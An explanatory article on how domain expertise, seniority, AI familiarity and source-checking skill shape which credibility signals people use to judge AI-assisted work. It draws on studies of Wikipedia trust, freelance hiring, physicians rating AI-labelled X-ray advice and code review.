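# How expertise changes which credibility signals people use to trust AI-assisted work

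## What are credibility signals, and how does AI assistance change them?

A credibility signal is anything a person takes as evidence that a piece of work deserves trust, such as a familiar name on the cover, a calculation that comes out right or a clean layout. Few people who receive a report, a diagnosis or a block of code can check all of it, so they rely on these signals for the rest. AI systems now produce many of them with almost no human effort, whether or not the underlying work is sound. Readers also differ in which signals they can interpret, so they can trust the same document to very different degrees.

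Suppose an employee of a heating company uses an AI system to draft a thirty-page analysis of the Polish heat pump market, with a growth forecast, a table of competitors and sixty references. The estimate of market size is wrong because it adds manufacturers' revenue to installers' revenue, which counts the pumps twice, since installers' prices already include what they paid for them. Three people read the analysis. A junior analyst, eight months into her job, sees a reference under every claim and a better-looking document than any she has written, and passes it on. A specialist who has followed the heating trade for ten years stops at the market size because it is nearly double the figure she remembers. The head of the department has a background in logistics and knows little about heat pumps. He checks who sent the file, remembers that the employee's last forecast was accurate, and asks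 whether she will defend the numbers in front of the board.

### Kinds of signal

All three are judging AI-assisted work, meaning work to which an AI system contributed substantially, whether a person or an AI agent put it together. The specialist used a *content signal*, a feature of the substance, such as accuracy or sound reasoning, which takes subject knowledge to assess. The junior analyst used *surface signals*, such as polish, length, layout and the presence of references. Whether the references support the claims is a matter of content. The department head used a *source signal*, which is information about who or what produced the work. Source signals include names, track records and labels that disclose AI use, though these labels can reduce trust in the person who applies them. The 3S-model, from research on trust in online information, uses much the same categories, which it calls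 semantic, surface and source features.

Whether a feature of the work counts as content or surface depends partly on the reader. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals a test that a large software company had used in hiring data scientists. Participants had to use an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a firm. The dataset doesn't record who left. When the researchers asked the agent for a solution in a single prompt, it constructed a stand-in label from the same variables it then used as predictors, and the resulting model had an accuracy of about 0.90 or more. This score is circular, so it doesn't measure how well the model predicts departures. Eleven of the 20 notebooks participants submitted had this flaw. A data scientist who asks where the label came from can recognize the problem,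 while anyone else sees the high score as another sign of polish.

*Provenance* is the record of which tools and people produced which parts of the work, and from which sources. An *accountability signal* is a sign that an identifiable person understands the work, vouches for it and will bear the consequences if it is wrong. Work can have either without the other. For example, a complete log of prompts shows where the market-size figure came from but doesn't make anyone answerable for it, and a person who signs the work may not know the figure's source. In *The Fabricated Front*, Van Nuenen, Sachdeva and Chopra (2026) combine both in the question of "who can stand behind the artifact". They used a language model to help code 1,250 interviews about AI at work and found this kind of provenance at issue, openly or potentially, in 45.1% of them. The share was 75.2% among scientists and 22.4%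 among people in creative jobs. These figures are uncertain because two human coders agreed only weakly with the language model on this category (a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) and tended to see it more often, which would raise the shares.

Stated trust differs from *reliance*, which means acting on AI output. Ma and colleagues found that people's stated willingness to delegate to the agent was only weakly related to how involved they stayed in the task. *Over-reliance* is accepting output that is wrong, as the junior analyst did, and *under-reliance* is rejecting output that is right. *Calibration* is the match between how much a person trusts work and how good the work is, and it should hold for each piece of work. If half of a firm's reports are sound, a manager who gives every report even odds is right on average but can't tell the sound reports from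 the others.

### Four things that people call expertise

The specialist has *domain expertise*, which is enough knowledge of heat pumps and their market to judge the content directly. The department head has *seniority*, which is rank or length of service. The two often go together because firms tend to promote knowledgeable people, but this department head has 25 years' standing and knows no more than the junior analyst about what the Polish market is worth.

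Familiarity with AI is a separate kind of expertise. A heavy user of language models knows that they can invent references and recognises their typical phrasing. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, a 2025 study of what makes writing read as generic machine output, points to earlier work in which people deeply familiar with AI text could reliably detect it from its vocabulary and structure, even without training. But knowing where a text came from is weak evidence about its quality, and the study notes that human writing can strike readers as slop and that plenty of AI writing does not. The junior analyst may well be the most familiar with AI of the three. Ma and colleagues accordingly asked their participants about domain skill and skill in using AI separately.

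Another skill is evaluating sources, as good librarians and fact-checkers do. It involves finding out whether a reference exists, who published it and where a quotation came from. One scientist in the interviews that Van Nuenen and colleagues analysed asks AI for references and then checks them, because about half the time the quotations do not exist. Anybody with patience and a search engine can do that, but recognising that a real source does not support a claim usually also requires knowledge of the subject.

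A study comparing "experts" with "novices" may have sorted people by any one of the four, and a result about one may not hold for the others.

### Why polish used to inform

A credibility signal is useful only if good work is more likely to show it than poor work. Suppose 80% of sound reports look polished but only 20% of unsound ones do, because people who understand a subject also tend to write it up with care. If half of all reports are sound, a polished report has an 80% chance of being sound. If AI assistance then raises the two shares to 95% and 90%, that chance falls to 51%. Half of all reports are still sound, but polish barely helps readers tell which ones, because sound and unsound reports are now almost equally likely to have it.

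The idea goes back to the economist Michael Spence, who argued in 1973 that a costly signal can separate able from less able people when it is easier for the able to send. The difference matters because if a good cover letter took everyone an evening to write, it would show who wanted the job but not who could do it.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, tested this on Freelancer.com, an online market where employers post small coding jobs and workers apply with a bid and a short written proposal. They measured how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before large language models (LLMs, the systems behind tools like ChatGPT) came into wide use, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored than average raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to pay more for tailoring, since it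 reflected effort, and effort predicted successful completion of the job. After LLMs spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion. Among proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, better-tailored ones had taken less effort than the others.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) examines how employers responded after that tool arrived in April 2023. Employers could not see who had used it. Across more than five million applications, the link between tailoring a letter and getting a callback (the employer opening a private conversation) fell by 52%. It weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool, but also by 36% for letters people wrote themselves. Employers meanwhile put more weight on the platform's reputation score, whose link to callbacks grew by 22%.

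Unusually, these data also allow a comparison between employers with and without hiring experience. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 51.0% among employers who had hired on the platform before the tool came out, and by 28.5% among those who had not. So employers with some practice at reading applications lost more of their trust in tailoring once the tool made it easier. But an employer could count as experienced after awarding a single project. This measures practice in choosing workers, which is little guide to their knowledge of code and none at all to their rank. Cui and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the old pool of applicants may explain the difference, but they do not test this against other explanations.

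It is less clear how much harm this causes. When Galdin and Silbert simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19% less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14% more often. Cui and colleagues looked at actual outcomes in the months after the launch and found no visible change in the share of jobs that led to a hire or to a completed project. These results can both be right, because an employer can hire a weaker worker and still get a completed project. Relying on reputation instead does not seem to fully make up for the lost information, because in Galdin and Silbert's estimates the characteristics that employers can observe, including reputation, account for only about 3% of the variation in ability.

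A finished document also used to be evidence of the time spent on it. Van Nuenen and colleagues coded interviews that included accounts of work where it had become hard to tell whether someone had done a lot of labour or a little. Of these accounts, 82.4% involved creating or allowing the confusion, and 5.5% involved avoiding it. One software developer "had AI do all the work" while appearing to lead the project.

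### When AI blurs a signal and when it sharpens one

None of this makes the loss inevitable. Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright (2026), in *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, work out the conditions under which AI makes it harder to tell experts from other people, and also the conditions under which it makes it easier. Their model has a sender, who writes a pitch such as a cover letter or a business plan, and a receiver, who reads it and wants to know how much expertise the sender has. The quality of the pitch is

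*s = a + e + G·b + ε*

where *a* is the sender's effort, *e* the sender's expertise, *b* the boost that AI would give to this particular sender's pitch, and *ε* random noise. *G* is 1 when AI is available and 0 when it is not. The receiver knows *G* but never sees *b*. All senders have the same incentive to work on their pitches, so effort does not tell them apart, and the receiver's average error comes to (1 − ρ²) times the variance of expertise, where ρ is the correlation between expertise and the quality of the pitch.

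AI can make expertise harder to judge only if the boost it gives, *b*, varies between pitches. If every pitch improved by the same amount, the receiver could subtract the boost. The paper illustrates its result with a variance of 1 for both expertise and noise, and 2 for the boost. With these values, the receiver's average error is 0.5 without AI and 0.75 with AI if the boost is unrelated to expertise, because the boost then acts as extra noise. If experts get more out of AI than others do, the boost carries information about expertise, and once the covariance between the two passes roughly 0.62, the receiver judges better than without AI. A strongly negative covariance can also help in principle, because the experts would then be the people with the bad pitches.

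The researchers tested which case holds in an experiment in the spring and summer of 2023 on Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. The 343 senders applied for jobs in data science or management consulting, or pitched start-ups in retail or education. Each wrote in one field where they had experience and one where they had none. They wrote each pitch first without ChatGPT, and were then allowed to use it on the same pitch. The 801 receivers all had experience in the field they judged. Each read eight pitches, knew which ones had ChatGPT's help, and estimated the probability that the writer had worked in the field. In total, the receivers made 6,440 evaluations.

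ChatGPT made the pitches better and more alike. Receivers' ratings rose by 4% to 6%, the language moved from the level of a final-year high-school student to that of a final-year college student, and the variance of the ratings fell by about 9%. Screening errors rose by 4% to 9%, as measured by the receivers' uncertainty and the logarithm of their squared error. A regression on the plain squared error (0.31 against 0.30) found no reliable difference, so the effect is real but small. Receivers put the average chance of expertise at 45% both with and without ChatGPT, when the truth was about 50% in both cases. This suggests that they discounted the better prose correctly on the whole, but became worse at telling which writers were experts. With ChatGPT, they were also willing to pay about $2 more per pitch, on a base of $37, for a background check or a market study.

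The text had never been a strong guide to a writer's expertise. Receivers put the chance of expertise above 80% in 734 cases across both conditions, and in 340 of those cases the writer had no experience in the field.

Across all senders, the estimated covariance between expertise and the boost from ChatGPT was slightly negative (−0.012, p = 0.072), so ChatGPT helped non-experts a little more. The covariance was −0.034 among senders from English-speaking countries and +0.056 among the rest, so in the second group ChatGPT helped experts more. It also reduced the logarithm of the squared error for that group, though the two groups did not differ significantly in the receivers' uncertainty. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* suggests that the groups differ because career educators in countries where English is not the main language know the field's English terms and can use them to guide ChatGPT, while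 outsiders with the same level of general English cannot.

Two features of the study's design limit how far it applies to the heat-pump report. Every receiver knew the field, so the experiment varied the writer's expertise but not the receiver's. The model also assumes that the receiver cares only about the person, as an employer might. A reader of a market analysis cares whether the analysis is right, and AI may actually improve it. The argument therefore applies only to the extent that AI makes the work look better than it is.

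Newer evidence from science comes close to the case of a strongly negative covariance, the extreme that Cowgill and colleagues had thought less likely. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) compared the complexity of papers' writing with peer reviewers' assessments. Complex writing went with better assessments in papers written without AI, but with worse ones in LLM-assisted manuscripts. A reader who knew which manuscripts were LLM-assisted could use this reversal to judge them, but in a mixed pile the two patterns work against each other, so the reader can learn very little from style.

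### Workslop

*Workslop* is AI output that looks complete but is poor. Researchers at BetterUp, a coaching company, and Stanford University popularized the word in *AI-Generated “Workslop” Is Destroying Productivity* (Niederhoffer, Kellerman et al., 2025). Their definition, as quoted by Fortune (2025), describes work that "lacks the substance to meaningfully advance a given task". In *Why Slop Matters*, Kommers et al. (2026) describe a similar gap between appearance and substance in AI slop generally. They use "superficial competence" to mean the appearance of a skill that would take real expertise to acquire without AI, and add that slop takes almost none of the effort such work would otherwise require.

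The most cited figure for the spread of workslop comes from BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it’s costing millions*, which reports that 40% of 1,150 full-time US desk workers surveyed online in September 2025 had received it in the previous month. (Another BetterUp page reports the same 40% from a sample of 1,004.) BetterUp sells a remedy for workslop. The figure also counts what recipients believed was workslop, so it excludes workslop they didn't recognize and may include human work that read like AI output. In the smaller sample, 54% of managers reported receiving workslop, compared with 38.5% of non-managers. Managers may get more documents from more people, or they may be quicker to call a document slop, and a survey of recipients can't show which explanation is right.

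## Why would knowing a subject change which signals a person uses?

A signal helps only readers who notice it and know what it means. In the heat pump report, the specialist could compare the market size with a figure she remembered, while the junior analyst had nothing to compare it with. Psychologists studied this difference long before generative AI, mostly by asking people to judge websites and Wikipedia articles. They found that people who know a subject pay more attention to content. But the experts in these studies also used other signals, and in one study they mentioned reputation far more often than the public did.

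### The 3S-model

*Trust in Online Information* (Lucassen, 2013) explains these differences with the 3S-model, which Lucassen and Jan Maarten Schraagen first published in 2011. The model builds on B. J. Fogg's theory that a feature of a text affects trust only if a reader notices it and then interprets it, for example by taking a long list of references as a sign of careful research. Lucassen and Schraagen added that readers with different kinds of knowledge notice different features.

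A reader with domain expertise can compare the text with what she already knows, so she can judge content signals such as accuracy, completeness and neutrality, called semantic features in the model. A reader with information skills knows in general how length, references or writing style relate to quality, so she can use these surface features on any subject. Experience with a source lets a reader use source features, so someone who has found a website reliable may trust its next article without examining it.

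Lucassen, Muilwijk and colleagues (2013), in *Topic Familiarity and Information Skills in Online Credibility Evaluation*, revised the model so that each kind of knowledge enables one route to trust. If a reader lacks the knowledge for a route, the features on that route cannot affect her judgment. Her conclusion then becomes part of her experience with the source. This can mislead her, because if she trusts a false article and never learns that it is false, she will remember the source as reliable.

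The routes overlap, and most readers use more than one. An expert knows which journals in her field are good, so she learns more from a list of references than an outsider does. Judging content can also be faster than checking surface features. References are a surface feature in the model, but looking up sixty of them takes hours, while recognizing a familiar fact takes a moment.

Older research on problem solving led Lucassen to expect that experts would look at the content. In 1981 Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked people to group physics problems by how similar their solutions were. Novices grouped problems that featured the same objects, such as a block on a slope, while experts grouped them by the physical principle needed to solve them. The two sets of groups had almost nothing in common.

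### Wikipedia articles with planted errors

Lucassen and Schraagen tested the model on 657 Dutch and Belgian internet users recruited through online forums. They counted the 317 who worked in the car industry or had cars as a hobby as experts, and the other 340 as novices. Each participant read one of three Dutch Wikipedia articles about car engines. Some saw the original, and others saw a version with the facts reversed for 25% or 50% of the concepts. In one altered article, V-engines took up more space than other engines, when in fact they take up less. The worst version also had an error in the opening definition. Layout and source were the same in every version, so a reader who knew nothing about engines had no reason to trust one less than another.

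Among the experts, 82.2% trusted the original article, 79.3% the version with errors in a quarter of the concepts, 71.3% the version with errors in half of them, and 64.6% the worst version. The novices' figures, in the same order, were 69.8%, 59.5%, 69.0% and 72.7%, with no reliable trend. This fits the model's prediction, but the evidence is weaker than these figures suggest. The experts' decline was barely statistically significant (p = 0.05), and Lucassen tested the two groups separately, which is weaker evidence than a direct test of whether they responded differently.

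Experts and novices differed more clearly in the reasons they gave. Of the experts who explained their answer, 38.2% referred mainly to the content, compared with 6.7% of the novices. Novices more often mentioned surface features (47.9% against 32.8%) and the article's source, Wikipedia (33.7% against 25.2%). Even so, 58% of the experts' explanations were about surface features or the source.

Nearly two thirds of the experts trusted an article that was wrong about half of what it covered. They could have caught many of the errors, because two garage owners shown the true and false statements side by side identified 92.3% of them correctly. Lucassen points out that nobody had told the participants to look for errors and that they gained nothing by being careful. They may have skimmed the text, recognized a few facts and assumed that the rest was right. He also concedes that a car enthusiast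 may not know much about engines. Both explanations are plausible, but skimming matters for the workplace because a specialist with many documents to read may do it too.

### Readers thinking aloud

When people explain their judgments afterwards, they may leave out much of what they did. Lucassen and Schraagen (2010), in *Trust in Wikipedia*, therefore asked 12 students to think aloud while judging articles, and found that the students relied mainly on features of the text, references and images. Lucassen and colleagues (2013) reused these transcripts and added 13 high-school students and 15 doctoral students. Each of the 40 participants judged ten articles, half of them on subjects the participant had called familiar in an interview. The articles also varied in quality, as graded by Wikipedia's editors.

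When the subject was familiar, 47.1% of remarks concerned content, compared with 31.2% when it was unfamiliar. Very little knowledge was enough to produce the difference. For example, one participant accepted a statement "because I traveled by airplane last year".

Content remarks made up 57.2% of the high-school students' remarks, the highest share of any group, compared with 36.3% for doctoral students. But the high-school students talked about content even when they knew nothing about the subject, because they had few other ways to judge an article. About 0.5% of their remarks mentioned references, compared with 28.4% for undergraduates and 33.4% for doctoral students. A count of content remarks therefore measures how often people try to judge content, and people who judge it badly may still try often.

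Lucassen and colleagues conclude that information skills helped the older students tell good articles from poor ones. Undergraduates and doctoral students trusted high-quality articles significantly more than low-quality ones, while the difference among high-school students was not statistically significant. But the averages make this conclusion doubtful. On a seven-point scale, the high-school students rated good articles 0.95 points higher than poor ones, a larger gap than the doctoral students' 0.53. There were only 13 high-school students, and their answers varied too much to establish an effect, but this does not show that there was none.

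Familiarity with the subject made no significant difference to trust in this study. That doesn't contradict the car engine experiment, because the poor articles in this one were mostly short and unfinished, and probably contained few errors for a knowledgeable reader to find.

### How much a signal is worth to each reader

The 3S-model describes which signals people can use. Probability theory adds a reason why they should weigh them differently. A reader who wants to know whether a report is sound can use Bayes' rule in this form:

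*posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio*

The prior odds are the odds that the report is sound before the reader has seen the signal. The likelihood ratio is the share of sound reports that show the signal, divided by the share of unsound reports that show it. A signal equally common in both has a ratio of 1, so seeing it doesn't change the odds.

In an invented example, 70% of the reports that reach a department are sound, so the prior odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.33. Before AI, 90% of sound reports and 30% of unsound ones look polished. Polish therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the odds that a report is sound to 7, a probability of 0.875. The table compares this with polish after AI has made it common, and with the checks that an expert and a novice can make.

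| Signal | Sound reports that show it | Unsound reports that show it | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the report is sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish before AI | 90% | 30% | 3.00 | 0.875 |
| Polish with AI | 95% | 85% | 1.12 | 0.72 |
| Passes an expert's check | 90% | 20% | 4.50 | 0.91 |
| Passes a novice's check | 90% | 75% | 1.20 | 0.74 |

Before AI, a novice could judge work by its polish almost as well as an expert could by checking its content, so relying on surface signals was sensible. With AI, a novice can learn very little from polish, and she cannot make up for that by checking the content herself.

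The expert loses information too, but less than the novice. Suppose both readers combine polish with their own check, and polish doesn't affect how likely a sound report, or an unsound one, is to pass that check. A polished report that passes the expert's check then has a 0.97 chance of being sound before AI and a 0.92 chance afterwards. For the novice, the chance falls from 0.89 to 0.76. If people use signals roughly in proportion to what they can learn from them, AI should widen the difference between experts and novices, because it leaves the expert with a good signal and the novice without one.

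But the invented expert is far better than the real ones in the experiment with car engines. If a participant's trust counts as a passed check, the experts passed 82.2% of the original articles and 64.6% of the worst ones, a ratio of only 1.27. An expert's approval would raise the chance from the same prior of 0.70 to 0.75, because an expert's check has a high ratio only if the expert actually does it. The novices' ratio was 0.96, so their approval carried essentially no information.

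### Experts use reputation too

*Experts vs. Online Consumers* (Stanford, Tauber and colleagues, 2002) found a more complicated pattern than experts judging content and everyone else judging appearance. Eight health experts and seven finance experts ranked ten websites in their own field and commented on each. In a parallel study, 2,684 members of the public compared pairs of websites, including the twenty the experts ranked.

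The public talked mostly about looks. Visual design came up in 41.8% of their comments on health sites and 54.6% of those on finance sites, compared with 7.6% and 16.4% of the experts' comments. The two groups of experts differed from each other in what they looked at instead:

| Subject of comment | Health experts | Finance experts |
|---|---|---|
| Name, reputation or affiliation | 43.9% | 10.5% |
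| Citation of sources | 25.8% | 0.0% |
| Motive of the company | 22.7% | 35.8% |
| Scope and amount of information | 19.7% | 40.3% |
| Bias in the information | 4.6% | 29.9% |
| Accuracy, without mention of sources | 1.5% | 0.0% |

The finance experts largely fit the idea that experts judge content. They wanted to know how much a site taught investors and whether it steered investors towards its own products, and they mentioned reputation less often than the public did. The health experts mentioned reputation more often than the public did, by 27.4 percentage points. All eight gave first place to the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, which the public ranked third. One of them wrote, "I don't have to look at their Web site (although I did!)".

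Stanford and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the two fields. Health sites are meant to report what research has established, so it matters who did the research and who reviewed it. Finance sites are usually meant to sell something, and nobody knows what an investment will return, so readers have more reason to look for bias. The task probably contributed too, because nobody can check a whole medical website for errors in one sitting.

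The health experts also used their knowledge when they judged by reputation. They knew how the agency reviews its information, whereas an outsider may know only that its name sounds official. Expertise can therefore make a source signal more informative, even though the 3S-model links expertise mainly to content.

With only fifteen experts, the percentages are rough. They also describe what people commented on, which may differ from what changed their minds. And the study assumed that the experts were the better judges, so it cannot show that the signals they used led to more accurate judgments.

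An experiment in Lucassen's thesis examined source signals more directly. He and Schraagen gave 41 students eight Wikipedia articles on familiar subjects, such as Facebook, or unfamiliar ones, such as the Indian city of Agartala. Half of the students saw the articles in Wikipedia's layout, and the others saw them as plain Word documents that didn't reveal their source. The researchers expected the source to matter less to readers who knew the subject, since they could judge the text for themselves.

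They found the opposite. On familiar subjects, average trust was 5.31 out of 7 when the source was hidden and 4.74 when it was visible. On unfamiliar subjects, it hardly changed (5.02 hidden, 4.90 visible). The drop on familiar subjects came almost entirely from low-quality articles, where trust fell from 5.02 to 4.13. Lucassen's explanation is that people who know a subject compare themselves with the authors and doubt that anonymous volunteers know more than they do. Readers who know nothing about the subject can assume that the volunteers know at least a little more.

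That explanation came after the result, and the result depends on two low-quality articles about familiar subjects, "Classical conditioning" and "Birthday". Familiarity with birthdays also falls well short of expertise. Still, the experiment gives reason not to assume that people who know a subject are indifferent to where a text came from. When the text itself leaves room for doubt, a knowledgeable reader may hold a doubtful source against it more than a novice does.

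### The skill of checking sources

Information skills are a separate part of the 3S-model, and people can be good at judging one kind of source and poor at judging another. In *Lateral Reading*, Wineburg and McGrew (2017) watched 10 historians with doctorates, 10 professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates evaluate live websites. Historians judge documents for a living, but most still work with paper archives.

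In one task, participants had ten minutes to compare articles about bullying from two medical organizations with similar names. The American Academy of Pediatrics has about 64,000 members. The American College of Pediatricians, which broke away from it over adoption by same-sex couples, has perhaps 200 to 500. The College's website has an official-looking logo, and its article has an abstract and a list of references.

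All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy's site more reliable. Many of the historians thought both sites were reliable, and 60% of the students preferred the splinter group's site. On a scale from 0 to 2 for how well participants described the splinter group, the fact-checkers averaged 2, the historians 0.7 and the students 0.16. Seven of the historians commented on the references, and several took them as evidence that the site was trustworthy.

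The fact-checkers used a method that Wineburg and McGrew call lateral reading. They left the unfamiliar site after an average of 32 seconds and opened new browser tabs to find what other people had written about the organization. One searched for the organization's name after only eight seconds on the page. The historians who left the page took 88 seconds on average, and two never left it. Most of the historians read the article closely, as they would an archival document, so they saw only what the organization had chosen to put there.

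The second task concerned minimumwage.com, a site that a public relations firm runs through an institute with a neutral name. Every fact-checker traced it to the firm or its owner, compared with six of the historians and 40% of the students. In the third task, participants had to find out who had paid for a lawsuit over teachers' job security. The students were the fastest, but fact-checkers chose websites more carefully and confirmed the answer more often.

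The historians knew no more about paediatrics or wage policy than the other participants did, so this study doesn't show that fact-checkers beat experts on the experts' own subject. A paediatrician would probably have recognized the splinter group at once. The scoring also rewarded participants for finding out who was behind a site, something fact-checkers practise. But the historians' difficulties show that general intelligence and long training in source criticism don't guarantee skill with an unfamiliar kind of document, though two of the ten historians worked much as the fact-checkers did.

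Lateral reading should help readers check the references in a market report that an employee generated with AI this morning, but it can't help them much in judging the report as a whole, because nobody outside the firm has written about it.

### What a colleague's approval adds

A reader who can check neither the content nor the source can ask someone who knows the subject. Philosophers have studied this as the novice/expert problem since Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how laypeople should decide which rival experts to believe. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes between trying to settle the question oneself and assessing how reliable the experts are. The first approach is unpromising because the novice lacks the experts' training. The department head in the heat pump example took the second when he looked at who had sent the file.

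In the invented case, the chance that the report is sound is 0.74 after the novice's own check. If an expert with the pass rates in the table then approves it, and the expert's errors are unrelated to the novice's, the chance rises to 0.93.

The same approval may be much less useful to another expert. Suppose that 1,000 reports arrive, of which 700 are sound. The first expert passes 630 sound reports and 60 unsound ones, so 91% of the reports she passes are sound. A colleague with the same pass rates then reviews these 690 reports. If her errors are unrelated to the first expert's, she passes 567 of the sound reports and 12 of the unsound ones, and the chance that a report with both approvals is sound rises to 98%. If her judgments match the first expert's exactly, she passes all 690, and the chance stays at 91%.

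Most colleagues fall in between. If the second expert passes 600 of the 630 sound reports and 48 of the 60 unsound ones, the chance that a report passed by both is sound rises from 91.3% to 92.6%. She is as accurate as before when she works alone, but her check adds only 1.3 percentage points here because she misses most of the errors that the first expert missed.

Goldman argued against simply counting how many experts hold a view, because he held that an opinion adds weight only if it is independent of those the novice has already counted. *When experts disagree* (2006) replies that this principle doesn't always hold. The invented numbers fit that reply, since the second approval becomes worthless only when the overlap is complete.

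Experts in the same field are likely to check many of the same things, because they learned the same things. If two heating specialists both compare the market size with a figure they remember, they will both miss a mistake that leaves the total plausible. An accountant who knows nothing about heat pumps might catch it by asking whether the manufacturers' revenue is already included in the installers' revenue.

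## Do experts react differently when told that AI was involved?

Readers can use a label disclosing AI involvement as a credibility signal, as they would other information about a work's source. In Lucassen's study, students trusted articles on familiar subjects less when they could see that the source was Wikipedia, and experts might likewise trust AI-labelled work less. The closest test comes from two experiments with physicians. In the first, the experts rated AI-labelled advice lower but followed it about as often as other advice. In the second, the experts did not rate it lower.

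### Chest X-rays with a false label

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, recruited 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each participant diagnosed eight cases online using an X-ray, a short patient history and diagnostic advice, which was correct in six cases and wrong in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

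Radiologists rated the quality of the advice 0.53 points lower on a seven-point scale when it carried the AI label (p = 0.001). Among the other physicians the difference was 0.22 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.165).

There is only thin evidence for this apparent effect of expertise. Gaube and colleagues analysed the two groups in separate models and didn't test whether the label mattered more to radiologists. The two estimates differ by 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22 (calculated from their individual standard errors of 0.15 and 0.16), so the difference could easily be due to chance.

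The groups differed much more clearly in how they responded to whether the advice was correct. Radiologists rated wrong advice 1.00 points lower than correct advice, while the other physicians rated it only 0.40 points lower. This difference of 0.60 (standard error about 0.17) fits the 3S-model. Even for the radiologists, the AI label mattered only about half as much as whether the advice was correct.

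Labeling advice as coming from AI rather than a colleague had no reliable effect on physicians' diagnoses. Radiologists performed 40.1% better with correct advice than with wrong advice, and the other physicians 37.5% better. When the advice was wrong, 27.5% of radiologists and 41.7% of the other physicians gave a wrong diagnosis every time. So although radiologists expressed a lower opinion of AI advice, they relied on it about as much as on a colleague's.

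Gaube and colleagues suggest that the difference in ratings may have been too small to affect a diagnosis, or that the ratings may not have reflected what the physicians really thought. It probably also mattered that the physicians saw the advice before they had formed an opinion. They may have searched the X-ray for whatever supported the advice, even if they doubted its source.

### The same cases with only correct advice

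Two years later the team used the same cases again. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, gave 223 physicians advice that was always correct, sometimes with arrows on the X-ray to show what the advice was based on. This time the label made almost no difference to the quality ratings. Radiologists rated AI-labelled advice 0.02 points higher than human-labelled advice, and the other physicians rated it 0.04 points lower. (The paper's abstract has physicians rating AI advice higher, but the main estimate is only 0.03 points, with p = 0.77.)

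Radiologists did become more confident in their own diagnoses when the advice carried the AI label, by 0.32 points out of seven. For the other physicians, the increase was 0.06 points and not significant. The researchers again didn't test the difference between the groups directly, but if the difference is real, the experts reacted more strongly to the label, and favourably.

Gaube and colleagues think radiologists may assume that an AI examines an X-ray differently from a person, which would make its agreement more valuable as confirmation. An emergency physician may see less difference between an AI and a human adviser because she expects both to know more than she does.

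The lower quality ratings may have disappeared because physicians in the first study had seen the supposed AI make mistakes, which people forgive less readily than human mistakes. This is the researchers' main suggestion, and differences between the two samples in attitudes to AI or knowledge of it didn't explain the change. The researchers compared ratings of correct advice without arrows, which both studies included. The average for AI-labelled advice rose from 4.96 in the first study to 5.28 in the second, while the average for human-labelled advice barely changed (5.28 and 5.26). So a few wrong answers may have led physicians to rate the AI's advice lower even when it was right. However, the two samples were recruited at different times, and the second study had fewer physicians than planned, so it may have missed small effects.

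If this explanation is right, it could also account for the radiologists' lower ratings in the first study. Readers can only hold an error against AI if they notice it, and radiologists were better at noticing errors. Their reaction to the label might therefore come from judging the content well rather than from a general dislike of machines. This is an inference from the two studies together, and neither was designed to test it.

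In the follow-up, when the X-ray had no arrows, the odds of a correct diagnosis were about twice as high with the AI label as with the human one. This looks like an improvement only because the advice was always correct, so physicians were accurate whenever they agreed with it. The same willingness to agree would have made them less accurate if the advice had been wrong.

### Labels on code

Developers face a similar decision in code review, where they accept or reject changes that someone else proposes. In *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) asked 385 participants to review a set of changes that included a suggested revision. They varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a human or to AI. They also took into account whether the revision was correct.

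The label had no statistically supported effect on the participants' decisions, but participants accepted more wrong revisions when the code was complex. Singh and colleagues also found no supported evidence that reviewers relied more on the label when the code was complex, which might be expected because even competent developers are less able to judge complex code. Interactions are hard to detect, however, so a small one between label and complexity may exist.

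A much smaller experiment did find an effect of disclosure. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 participants, most of them students, three Java programs with code from GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. The researchers had chosen prompts that made Copilot produce errors, such as a lion with feathers in a zoo program. They told only half of the participants that Copilot had written the code. Of the 14 who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realized an AI system had written it.

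The informed participants fixed 57.7% of the bugs, compared with 44.6% in the other group (p = 0.042). They also reported more effort and spent less time reading the task instructions. They seemed to search through the code more, using features such as "find usages" 4.6 times per task compared with 2.8, but the evidence for this difference is weaker (p = 0.078).

In interviews, some participants said that knowing the origin of code might help because they thought Copilot usually got the syntax right and made its mistakes in the logic. One said they would therefore concentrate on the logic of AI-generated code. A label is more useful to readers who know how an AI system tends to fail, because they know where to look. But this knowledge goes out of date, so a developer who expects the errors of older systems may look for the wrong ones in code from a current system.

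Another explanation is that the informed participants got more help from Copilot. They used it about 11 times per task, compared with 6 in the other group (p = 0.093). Hearing its name may have reminded them that it was available, and its suggestions may have led to some of the additional repairs.

The two experiments also had different designs. Tang and colleagues compared an AI label with no information, while Singh and colleagues compared it with a human label. Every section of code that Tang's participants had to repair contained a bug, so extra suspicion could only help them, and the experiment couldn't show whether the label would also have led them to rewrite correct code. In Singh's experiment, some of the revisions were correct, so participants could be too suspicious as well as too trusting.

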